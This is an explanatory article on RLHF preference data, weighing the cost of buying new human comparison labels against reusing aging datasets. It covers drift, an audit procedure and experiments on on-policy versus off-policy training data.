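# Buying new human preference labels or reusing existing datasets

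## What is being bought and what is being reused

Developers of chatbots and other language models train them partly on human judgement. They show a person a prompt with two answers and ask which answer is better. Each judgement is called a preference label, and the prompt with its two answers is called a comparison. Training takes thousands of labels, sometimes more than a million, and each one costs money. A team that has done this before usually still has the labels people made for an earlier model's answers, and reusing them costs almost nothing. But the model has changed since then, and the annotators' standards may have changed too, so the team has to decide how much to spend on new labels and how far it can rely on the old ones.

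### From a label to a new model

Preference labels are used late in a model's training. Developers first train the model to predict text, then fine-tune it on worked examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, explain that this stage uses comparisons because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal answer from scratch.

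Most developers turn the labels into a training signal by way of a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Nobody can observe the true score of an answer. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices by assuming that only the difference between them matters. If answer A has score a and answer B has score b, then

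P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If a is 1.5 and b is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 labels in 100 should favour A. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would also give 73, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt. The training program fits the reward model by adjusting the scores to make the labels people gave as probable as possible. If an annotator picks B in the example, the program raises b and lowers a, and the adjustment is nearly three times as large as it would be after a label for A.

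The developers then train the language model. They call it the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The reward model's scores replace the annotators' judgments on answers that no annotator has seen. These scores can be badly wrong, so the algorithm also penalizes the policy for moving far from its starting point.

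Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley-Terry formula but replaces the reward model's score with how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the starting model did. Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DPO is simpler to run, but it learns only from the answers in the dataset.

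Training on either new or existing comparisons produces a new policy, which gives different answers from the policy that produced the comparisons. A comparison is on-policy if its answers come from the current policy or a very recent version of it, and off-policy if they come from another model or an older version. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, notes that "on-policy" is used more loosely for preference data, where answers from the same family of models qualify, than elsewhere in reinforcement learning, where it refers to data from the very latest version of the policy. Practitioners generally assume that on-policy comparisons train a model best, and some experiments support this. This is a problem for reuse because each successful round of training makes the existing dataset more off-policy.

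### Two ways a dataset ages

In coverage drift, a dataset goes out of date while every label in it stays correct, because the current model no longer gives the kind of answers that were labelled. Suppose last year's model often got its facts wrong. Annotators spent much of their time choosing between a right answer and a wrong one, so their labels train a reward model to favour accuracy. This year's model makes few such mistakes, and the usual choice is between two accurate answers, one terse and one thorough.

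*Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta collected preference labels for its open models in weekly batches and gathered new ones on the latest model before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on unfamiliar answers. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When annotators judged finished conversations, a reward model trained on labels up to September 2024 agreed with them on 72.5% of that month's comparisons, but on only 55% to 58% in the October, November and December batches, where chance would give 50%. When annotators chatted with the characters live, the same model's accuracy started at 61% and was no higher than about 51% on later batches.

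Nie and colleagues retrained the reward model as each batch arrived. Accuracy on the new batch rose to between 72% and 74% for finished conversations, and accuracy on the September batch did not fall. This looks like coverage drift, since a change in annotators' preferences would probably have lowered accuracy on the September batch. The evidence is not conclusive, because the later models also trained on the September labels, but the team had also kept its annotation guidelines almost constant and credits this for how well the batches fit together.

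Guidelines can change, and this is the most obvious cause of judgement drift, where people asked today would label an old comparison differently. Nie and colleagues adjusted their guidelines after one version of their model overused emojis. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem at OpenAI, where human safety data go out of date as the rules evolve. Labels can also be wrong from the start. The paper reports that some annotators ranking replies to requests about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which does not help users in other countries. Mu, Helyar and colleagues write that fixing such problems often means relabelling the data or collecting more.

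People's standards may also change without new instructions as they get used to better answers. In *Lecture 8*, a 2026 lecture on preference data, Lambert lists drift "during and after labeling" among the ways real preferences break the assumptions behind a fixed score. There is little evidence on the size of the effect. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), earlier research had not examined whether people would judge the same comparison differently later.

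Anyone measuring drift has to separate it from ordinary inconsistency. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their judgements after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The figure was 74% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". With so small a sample, the overall figure could be off by ten points or more in either direction. Even so, if a team relabels some old comparisons and a third of the verdicts change, ordinary inconsistency may explain all of it.

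The two kinds of drift call for different spending. Under coverage drift, the old labels don't cover the current policy's answers, so the money should go on labelling those answers, and the old labels can stay in the training set. Under judgement drift, the old labels conflict with the new ones until someone relabels them, reduces their weight or removes them. A dataset can have both kinds at once. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes a variant of DPO for preferences that change over time. Its experiments used artificial drift. In one, labels followed a helpfulness score up to a chosen date and a safety score after it. The variant's advantage over methods that assume fixed preferences grew as the switch came later. This is good evidence that an algorithm can handle judgement drift when there is a lot of it, but the experiments don't measure how much of it real datasets contain.

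### What a label costs

The most widely repeated price for a human preference label, $0.67, is an estimate that no one is known to have paid. It comes from an appendix to *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human labels with labels from a language model. The appendix multiplies Google Cloud's rate for classification work at the time, about 11 cents per 50 words, by the 304 words in a typical task, a document with two summaries of it. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators and the higher rates that experts charge. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) later cited it as the labels' actual cost.

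*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports paying $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison in a real project, with each comparison taking an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate $1.30 to $1.55 per sample by dividing what an earlier project paid crowdworkers, at least $60,000, by the number of samples. Their estimate also covers only labour. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the going rate at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. Much of the spread presumably reflects the task, since choosing between two short summaries is quicker than checking two long pieces of code.

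The price per label also excludes the work of finding a vendor, negotiating a contract and writing instructions that cover the awkward cases. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly deliveries. The early batches are mainly for calibration, and the buyer should expect to discard more of them than of the later ones. His example of a smaller contract is worth around $500,000, and he warns that vendors put big customers first, so a team with a few thousand dollars may have to wait. Discarded labels raise the price of the usable ones. If a vendor charges $1.30 per label and a third are unusable, each usable label costs $1.95.

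New labels also take time to collect. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, and the whole effort took about nine months. At that pace, 10,000 labels take three to five weeks. If the team keeps training its model in the meantime, the labels start to go out of date before the last ones arrive.

Language models can label comparisons far more cheaply than people can. Banerjee and colleagues generated whole comparisons, answers and labels together, for one or two cents each. In their helpfulness tests, this synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000. Human data did better only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models they trained; on summarization it never did better. A language model judged the results, although it agreed with two human readers about as often as they agreed with each other. The case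 for paying people is therefore weakest when the budget is small. It also depends on what the labels are for, because a synthetic label records the labelling model's preference, and checking whether that matches what people want requires human labels.

Outsiders cannot tell how typical any of these figures are. Raghavendra and colleagues note that the developers of leading models usually do not disclose what they pay for annotation. As of 2026, according to Lambert, no open model had come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it; the largest recent public sets are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Developers rarely publish their labelling instructions either. OpenAI published the ones for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022, but Lambert says they were later deleted, though he recovered a copy. Public knowledge about the value of old and new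 labels therefore comes mostly from academic experiments and a handful of company reports.

### A team with 40,000 old comparisons

In a hypothetical example, a team has 40,000 comparisons that annotators labelled a year ago, all of answers from an earlier version of its model. It has $20,000 to spend and assumes a price of $2 per usable new label, which allows for some waste, so it can buy at most 10,000.

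Even if it spends everything on new comparisons, the old ones will outnumber them four to one. If it then pools the two and treats every label alike, 80% of its training set will be judgments of a model it no longer uses. Replacing the old set at today's price would cost $80,000, but that figure is a poor guide to what the set is worth now, which could be most of that sum or close to nothing. Rejudging an old comparison to find out also costs about $2, so checking 500 old labels leaves money for about 500 fewer new ones.

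### Three statistical traditions

Statisticians have worked on problems like the team's for decades, mostly in medicine and industry. In an adaptive clinical trial, investigators look at interim results at planned points and may change course under rules set beforehand. They might stop early because the drug clearly works or has almost no chance of working, or they might recruit more patients than planned. The team must similarly decide whether to order all 10,000 labels at once or 2,000 at a time, and what result would justify stopping and keeping the rest of the money. Trial statisticians also have methods for giving patients from past trials reduced weight, which is close to what the team wants to do with its old comparisons.

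Response-adaptive randomization, a method from clinical trials, could help the team choose which prompts to label next. In a trial, it changes the odds of assigning each treatment according to the results so far, so a drug that is ahead after 100 patients might be given to the next patient with a probability of 60% instead of 50%. The team could use kinds of prompt in place of treatments. If labels on medical questions have been improving the reward model and labels on small talk have not, the next batch can include more medical questions. Some small talk would still be labeled by chance, so the team would notice if those labels started to help.

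Optimal experimental design is about choosing which measurements to take. An engineer who can afford twenty test runs picks the settings that will most reduce uncertainty about the result. The team can afford 10,000 labels and can generate millions of candidate comparisons, so it has to choose which comparisons to label. Roughly, a label is most informative when the two answers differ a lot and the reward model cannot predict which one people will prefer.

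Liu and colleagues call the choice of comparisons a "sequential design problem", in which each label should improve the reward model as much as a limited budget allows, and they review several methods that already apply optimal design to it directly. The methods from clinical trials have less support, because much of what they offer a labelling team is analogy that hasn't been tested on language models. The analogy also has clear weaknesses. A drug stays the same throughout a trial, whereas the team's policy changes after every round because of that round's labels. Response-adaptive trials also shift patients towards the better treatment partly for the patients' own sake. An annotator gains nothing from seeing the better answer, so the team has to decide what counts as a good result before it can shift its labels towards one.

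## Testing whether the old labels still hold

The team can pay for a small audit to find out how well the labels on its 40,000 old comparisons still hold. The audit needs two random samples and some repeated labels. The samples should be random because the team would learn little about the rest of the dataset by checking only comparisons that already look suspicious.

### The audit in three steps

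Before buying anything, the team sets aside 2,000 old comparisons at random and trains a reward model on the other 38,000. The baseline is how often the model's predictions match the 2,000 held-out labels.

In step one, today's annotators relabel some of those 2,000 comparisons without seeing last year's verdicts. The answers are the same as before, so this step detects judgement drift. Ordinary inconsistency will change some verdicts anyway, so the team should check which way the changes go. Suppose annotators relabel 600 comparisons and change 192 verdicts, all on pairs where one answer is longer. If they are merely inconsistent, switches to the longer answer should be about as common as switches to the shorter one, with 82 to 110 in each direction. A split of 130 to 62 would suggest that annotators' taste in length has changed.

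In step two, the current policy writes two answers to each prompt in a random sample, annotators choose the one they prefer, and the team counts how often the old reward model picks the same answer. This detects coverage drift. The relevant quantity is the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on the answers it learned from and on those of the policy it helped to train, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls a "reward-model generalization gap".

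A large old dataset does not prevent this gap, as Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) explain in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model cannot match human judgement everywhere, so training makes it fit best on the labelled answers, which came from the starting policy. Once the policy changes, it produces answers where the fit is worse, and even unlimited labels on the starting policy's answers may not remove this error. In a small simulation where the true reward was known, the reward model became less accurate as the policy changed, and the policy's true reward rose and then fell.

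In step three, two people independently label the same subset of comparisons from each sample. People agree less often when two answers are close in quality, and a better policy may well produce closer pairs. The old reward model would then agree with fewer labels even if it judged answers as well as before. Comparing the two people's labels shows how much agreement is possible.

Small changes in procedure can look like drift. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people judged 120 pairs of answers, and 63% of their disagreements were between a tie and a definite choice. Adding or removing a "tie" button could therefore change many verdicts. The team should keep last year's form and shuffle both samples into the same sessions, so that a tired annotator affects both equally. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) studied how similar people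 found pairs of answers, and used two further checks that would also work for preferences. Annotators saw some pairs again after a long delay, with the order of the answers reversed. Other pairs contained the same answer twice, to catch anyone who was not reading.

### Reading a nine-point gap

Six hundred labels for step one and 600 for step two cost $2,400. That leaves $17,600, or 8,800 labels, and the second labels for step three come out of those. Suppose the old reward model agrees with 70% of the 2,000 held-out old labels and 61% of the 600 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

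√(0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 600) = √(0.000105 + 0.000397) ≈ 0.0224

The gap is 9 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 4.6 to 13.4 (1.96 standard errors, or 4.4 points, in each direction). It is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be modest or large. Nearly four fifths of the variance comes from the 600 new labels, so holding out more old ones would barely narrow the interval. An audit of this size would miss a true gap of 3 or 4 points more often than not.

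The gap doesn't show which kind of drift caused it, because the baseline labels are last year's judgements of last year's answers, while the new labels are today's judgements of today's answers. The relabelled comparisons from step one help separate the two changes, since they are today's judgements of last year's answers. If the old reward model agrees with 69% of them, only one of the nine points appeared when the judgements changed, and the other eight appeared when the answers changed. The table shows this pattern and three others.

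| Last year's labels, old answers | Today's labels, old answers | Today's labels, new answers | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 69% | 68% | Little drift of either kind. The team can rely on the old labels and buy fewer new ones. |
| 70% | 69% | 61% | Coverage drift, or new answers that are harder to tell apart. Second labels help to separate the two. |
| 70% | 62% | 61% | Judgement drift. The team should relabel the affected comparisons, reduce their weight or drop them. |
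| 70% | 65% | 61% | Probably some of both. |

The differences between rows are small compared with the uncertainty. With 600 labels in each of the last two columns, the eight-point difference in the second row has an interval of about 2.6 to 13.4 points. The true difference in the last row could easily match that in either of the two rows above it.

If the baseline is low, the labels may have been poor from the start. In *RLTHF* (2025), the predictions of a reward model trained on all the human labels in two public datasets did not match 25% of the labels in the conversation dataset and 20% in the summary dataset. Reversing those labels before DPO raised the trained model's win rate against its starting point from 51.0% to 55.7% on conversations and from 59.4% to 60.2% on summaries. Many of the reversed labels were probably mistakes, but reversing them also made the labels more consistent,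 which may have helped even where the original labels were right.

### How much agreement is possible

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two annotators agree 91% of the time if the answers' scores differ by 3, but only 61% if the scores differ by 1. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise simulates annotators who make more mistakes on close pairs, and cites psychological research in support.

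Agreement between listeners can fall sharply as synthetic speech improves. *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards* (2026) found that, on pairs with a clear majority, individual listeners sided with that majority 88.7% of the time for recordings with many audible flaws and 76.4% for clips from four commercial systems. When the researchers split the 15 listeners for each commercial pair into two random groups, the groups' majorities matched only 53% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 81% for the flawed recordings.

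A reward model's accuracy therefore means little without a human score to compare it with. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about AI-made graphic design, a single rater matched the verdict of a five-person panel 74.1% of the time on average. According to the paper, a model that scores above 78% on this data has probably been exposed to the test labels.

A simple calculation turns agreement between two people into a ceiling for a reward model. Assume that every annotator picks the better answer with probability r and that their mistakes are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement, A, is

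A = r² + (1 − r)², which gives r = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If an annotator's label is correct with probability r, a perfect reward model would agree with that label with probability r. *TripScore* (2025) applies a version of this to travel plans, with three possible verdicts. There, 71.7% agreement between annotators implies that a perfect model would agree with a single label about 84% of the time.

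Suppose two of the team's annotators agree on 68% of the old comparisons and 58% of the new ones. The ceilings are then 80% and 70%. To agree with 70% of the old labels, the reward model must pick the better answer about 83% of the time. At the same accuracy on the new answers, it would agree with about 63% of the new labels, close to the 61% the team found. Most of the nine-point gap would then come from pairs that are harder to judge, and little from coverage drift. If the annotators agreed on 68% of both sets, none of the gap would come from harder pairs.

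This calculation is rough because it treats every comparison as equally difficult, and because near 50% a small change in agreement moves the ceiling a lot. Even with second labels on all 600 new comparisons, which would cost $1,200, agreement of 58% would leave the ceiling anywhere from 64% to 74%. The second label should come from a different person. Asking the same person twice, as *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did, measures that person's consistency but leaves out differences between people, which also affect the reward model.

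### What changes people's judgements

New guidelines are the easiest cause of changed verdicts to check. If most of the changed verdicts concern a subject where the instructions changed, such as self-harm, the team can relabel the examples on that subject and keep the rest.

A vendor may also have replaced many of last year's annotators. In a case study, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that much of the disagreement came from stable differences between annotators, and that certain pairs regularly agreed or disagreed. A new group can therefore produce different labels even if nobody has changed their mind. To test for this, the team can ask the vendor to include some of last year's annotators. If the returning annotators repeat the old labels and the new ones don't, the labels differ because the group changed, and the team has to decide whose judgement better represents its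 users.

Tired annotators may start giving the same answer repeatedly. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people labelling the sentiment of texts. Their average run of identical labels rose from about 1.4 or 1.5 at first to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth and seventh batches. Two also produced more runs of five or more identical labels in the later batches, where agreement fell most steeply. Three people are too few to show how common this is, but any team whose vendor supplies timestamps can check for it at no cost.

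Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distress could also change labels. People who work for long periods on prompts about abuse or self-harm might start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort over answers that move on to practical help. If 20% of labels came from people in this state, and it made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, the overall preference would shift by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the shift. A move from 50% to 53% changes the fitted difference in scores by only 0.12, but training can magnify it. A penalty weight of 0.1 would more than triple the odds of the comforting answer relative to the other, according to the standard formula for the best policy under a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

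The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no results yet. Its evidence that annotation work causes lasting strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. The proposed pilot would collect answers to 200 prompts from three versions of an open model and test whether measures of emotional style are reliable. It would not show that annotators' distress caused any differences found. A more direct test would check whether annotators' preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing material, but this requires records that companies rarely release.

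A team with its own records could look for gradual change within a session and for jumps when guidelines or workloads change. If it finds neither after controlling for topic and model version, the hypothesis is weaker. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also point out that held-out labels from the same annotators share the same bias, so a reward model can reproduce that bias and still score well on them. The audit's relabelling would likewise miss any bias that last year's and today's annotators share. The team would have some chance of detecting it if a second vendor labelled part of the sample.

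Shared working conditions also make the audit less precise than the earlier calculation implies. If labels come in clusters of n with correlation ρ within each cluster, the sample carries as much information as an independent sample smaller by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. In the paper's illustration, 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200, with a correlation of 0.1, provide about as much information as 48 independent people. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference annotators, but even a small one matters. The formula also applies when each cluster is one person's labels. If 12 people each supply 50 of the team's new labels, with a correlation of 0.02, the 600 labels count as about 300 independent ones, and the interval around the nine-point gap widens to roughly 3 to 15 points. Spreading the work over more annotators reduces this problem.

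Some labels may not record a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research from the 1960s in which people often gave unrelated answers when asked the same political questions months apart. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Later psychological research found that people often form a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind. Both could happen when an annotator judges whether an answer is harmful or politically neutral.

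Ghafouri and colleagues checked how consistently people rated similar content in two public datasets that used a scale from 0 to 100. They found pairs of very similar items rated by the same person and counted how often the two scores differed by at least 15 points. This happened in 136 of 683 cases in one dataset and 240 of 673 in the other. One person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, three times and gave it scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another person gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

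The less consistent half of annotators rated content as about 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Because this difference is systematic, averaging over more people would not correct it. But it isn't clear that the less consistent annotators were wrong, and the study did not test whether removing them produces a better reward model.

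These results also concern ratings of single items, and choosing between two concrete answers is usually easier. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Inattention may also explain some of the changes, although the researchers report that people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent. The argument matters most to the team for comparisons where second labels agree with the first little more often than chance, perhaps those involving greetings and small talk. Last year's labels on those comparisons are of little use, but buying new ones would waste money.

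If the relabelled comparisons prove useful, the team can keep them as an anchor set and have annotators label them again in every round to track how the labels change.

### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Scoring the old reward model on a public benchmark or on held-out old labels is cheaper than an audit, but neither shows how it will perform on the current policy's answers. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from a smaller model and tested them on several preference datasets. Some did well on held-out comparisons from the dataset they were trained on but poorly on others. One trained on HelpSteer3 beat the smaller model by 0.33 points on that dataset but was 2.61 points worse on another set of comparisons about helpfulness. The datasets differ in their annotators as well as their answers, so these results don't separate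 gaps in coverage from differences in judgement.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, tested what a reward model's benchmark score predicts about training with it. In most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing would score 25%. They used each of 17 reward models to train the same language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. They averaged each trained model's results over nine tests of ability. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version trained with direct preference optimization (DPO) averaged 60.3.

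Nine of the reward models came from the same family as the language model and were trained on prompts like those used in the reinforcement learning. Their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. Another five scored higher on the benchmark, from 65.6 to 72.9, yet their policies averaged only 54.5 to 58.5. Three of these five came from a different base model, which the paper calls off-policy, and the other two were trained only on prompts unlike those used in the reinforcement learning. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, produced the weakest policy of the five, barely better than the starting model.

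The benchmark did identify the remaining three reward models as very bad. The researchers had trained these on reversed labels. They scored between 6.1 and 42.0, and their policies averaged 38.0 to 56.4. Benchmark scores also predicted how well a reward model could choose the best of 16 answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. The failure appeared when a policy was trained against a reward model's scores, which is how the team plans to use its reward model.

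This experiment did not test old labels. "Off-policy" referred to the reward model's base model, and in one of the two training sets GPT-4o, not people, judged the answers. The experiment still gives the team a reason not to reuse last year's reward model unchanged. Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy a good reward model's training recipe within their own setup instead of taking the finished model. The team can do this without paying for new labels by training a new reward model from its current language model on the old comparisons. It should audit this new reward model, not last year's.

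Good agreement in step two would not guarantee good training. Malik and colleagues cite earlier work showing that results also depend on how widely a reward model's scores vary across the policy's answers to a prompt. If the reward model gives them all nearly the same score, the policy has little to learn from, even when the ranking is right. Agreement also does not show whether fresh comparisons would train the policy better than old ones, which may depend on the policy's stage of training.

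## What experiments show about fresh and old comparisons

To test whether fresh comparisons train a policy better, researchers have trained the same model on answers from different sources and kept most other things the same. Human labels for every variant would cost too much, so a reward model usually labels the answers instead. Training on the current policy's answers usually works better, sometimes by a wide margin, but some weaker models have learned more from other models' answers.

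### Ten times fewer labels

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of collecting labels at Google DeepMind. All four started from a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters, trained on worked examples but not yet on preferences. The 200,000 training prompts had one label each, and the labels arrived in batches of 64.

The labels came from a simulator, a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers and chose between them at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities based on the scores. As a result, it sometimes picked the worse answer, as people do.

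| Variant | Whose answers the simulator labelled | When the models changed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model's | Once, after all the labels were in |
| Periodic | The latest policy's, with a new policy every 25,600 labels | Retrained from the starting point on all labels so far, every 25,600 labels |
| Online | The latest policy's, with a new policy every 64 labels | A small update to the reward model and the policy after every batch |
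| Online with information-directed exploration | As online, but using the two answers out of 16 whose outcome the reward model was least sure of | As online |

The researchers measured how often each trained policy beat the starting model on 1,000 new prompts, using the same simulator as judge. With fewer than 20,000 labels, information-directed exploration reached a win rate that the offline variant needed more than 200,000 labels to match. At $2 per label, the first would cost less than $40,000 and the second more than $400,000. Earlier work on choosing informative comparisons had reported savings of two to five times.

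The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, which nobody has measured. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each variant's results, with the win rate after n labels given by

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 × (n / a)^(−b)

where a and b are constants chosen to fit the data. Extending the curves, they expect a million labels with exploration to match a billion offline labels. That is 5,000 times as many labels as there were training prompts, and the answer is very sensitive to b. If the offline curve passed through the same point at 200,000 labels but its b were a tenth larger, the projected saving would be about 460 times instead of 1,000.

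Fresh answers explain only part of the tenfold saving, because the best variant also chose its pairs by predicted disagreement. The plain online and periodic variants did much better than the offline one. They still fell short of the best variant, according to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter article on the paper. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got much worse. The researchers prevented this by adding a small positive constant to each training signal.

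No variant started with labels from an older model. Even the offline labels were for answers from the model about to be trained, whereas the team's 40,000 comparisons are for answers from a model it no longer uses. The experiment therefore compares ways of buying labels and provides little evidence about how much old ones are worth.

The team would also find the winning method hard to copy. At the pace reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, annotators take about an hour to produce 64 labels, so the team would have to update both models every hour and send out new answers immediately, which is impossible with a vendor that delivers once a week. The periodic variant is closer to what a vendor can offer, but its first new policy came after 25,600 labels, more than twice what the team can buy.

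### How often to refresh the answers

Updating after every batch may not be necessary. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often they replaced the copy of the model that wrote the answers. They replaced it after every training step in one variant, after every 5, 10 or 100 steps in others, and never in the offline variant.

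AlpacaEval 2.0 tests general helpfulness by having a GPT-4 model compare answers to 805 prompts with reference answers, with a correction that removes the advantage of longer answers. The starting model's win rate was 27.3%. The win rate rose to 53.2% with offline training, 81.6% when the copy was replaced every ten steps, and 83.1% when it was replaced at every step. On Math500, a mathematics test, the offline model solved 53.7% of the problems, while models trained with a new copy every 100 steps or every step solved about 59%.

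These results favour buying labels in several batches over placing one large order. They don't show how few batches are enough, since the helpfulness run used a new copy every ten steps for 1,500 steps, or about 150 refreshes, whereas the team might manage five. Labels were also free in this experiment, because a reward model ranked the helpfulness answers and a program checked the mathematics.

The order in which a policy is trained on comparisons may also matter. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) took all the comparisons from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. Training on them in their original order should have reproduced the online run, but training on the shuffled set worked little better than training on ordinary offline data. Good coverage was therefore not enough, and a team that reuses data from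 someone else's online run might not get the same benefit.

### Two rounds in every order

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with two rounds of DPO, trying every order of on-policy and off-policy data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already been through preference training, while Zephyr-7B and the smaller Phi-2 had learned only from worked examples.

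The off-policy answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 comparisons between answers written by several other models. For the on-policy data, the model being trained wrote two new answers to each of the same prompts. PairRM, a small model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, labelled both sets. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

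| Training data | Llama-3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

In the first round, on-policy data improved Llama-3 by 9.5 points and off-policy data improved it by 3.1. Zephyr gained less than half as much from on-policy data as from off-policy data. But after Zephyr had one round of off-policy data, on-policy data added 12.5 points to its win rate, while more off-policy data added 3.0.

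On-policy data made Phi-2 worse, both in the first round and after a round of off-policy data. This evidence is weak because Phi-2's win rates all lie between 4% and 7%, and with 805 test prompts, sampling error alone is about 0.8 points on each.

The three rows that need exactly one round of new labels are the most useful to a team that already owns off-policy comparisons. Llama-3 reached 34.0% on new data alone, 36.4% on new data followed by old, and 40.6% on old data followed by new. Zephyr reached 13.7%, 22.2% and 33.3%. Starting with the existing data therefore helped both models a great deal at no extra labelling cost, though some of the gain may come from a second round of training. With two rounds of new labels, Llama-3 reached 44.5%, only four points higher than with old data followed by new, and Zephyr reached 19.2%, far below its 33.3%.

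The team's own old comparisons will probably produce smaller gains than these, because all the answers in them come from an earlier version of the team's model. UltraFeedback contains answers from a variety of models, some of which may write better answers than Zephyr.

### Diverse answers first, good answers later

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing preference training into two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the model has learned little about what people like and rarely writes a very good answer, so it learns most from diverse answers. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, it has learned the basics and learns most from high-quality answers. On this account, Llama-3 was in the later stage from the start, Phi-2 never left the earlier one, and Zephyr moved from the earlier to the later after a round of training on UltraFeedback.

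They tested the explanation by training Zephyr on answers written by Llama-3. Like the answers in UltraFeedback, these were off-policy for Zephyr, but they were less diverse and of higher quality. After a correction for length, GPT-4 picked a random Llama-3 answer over UltraFeedback's preferred answer about 59% of the time. If only freshness mattered, the two off-policy sets should have had similar effects.

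In the first round, training on Llama-3's answers improved Zephyr by 5.4 points, about as much as training on Zephyr's own answers (5.6) and far less than training on UltraFeedback (12.7). After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round on Llama-3's answers added 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback and 12.5 for Zephyr's own answers. Diversity and quality therefore seem to matter apart from freshness, though freshness may still have helped in the second round, where Zephyr's own answers did best. This explanation is plausible but not well established, because the experiment tested only one model and one alternative dataset.

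### A test for choosing the next round's data

Sun and colleagues also propose a "boundary measurement" to find out which stage a model is in before anyone pays for a full round of training.

1. Take a sample of prompts for which the old dataset has two answers. The researchers used 2,000.
2. Have the current policy write two new answers to each prompt.
3. Pair each new answer with each old one, which gives four pairs per prompt.
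4. Have a judge pick the better answer in every pair, and calculate the share of pairs that the new answers win.
5. If the share is above one half, use on-policy comparisons for the next round. If it is below one half, use the old dataset.

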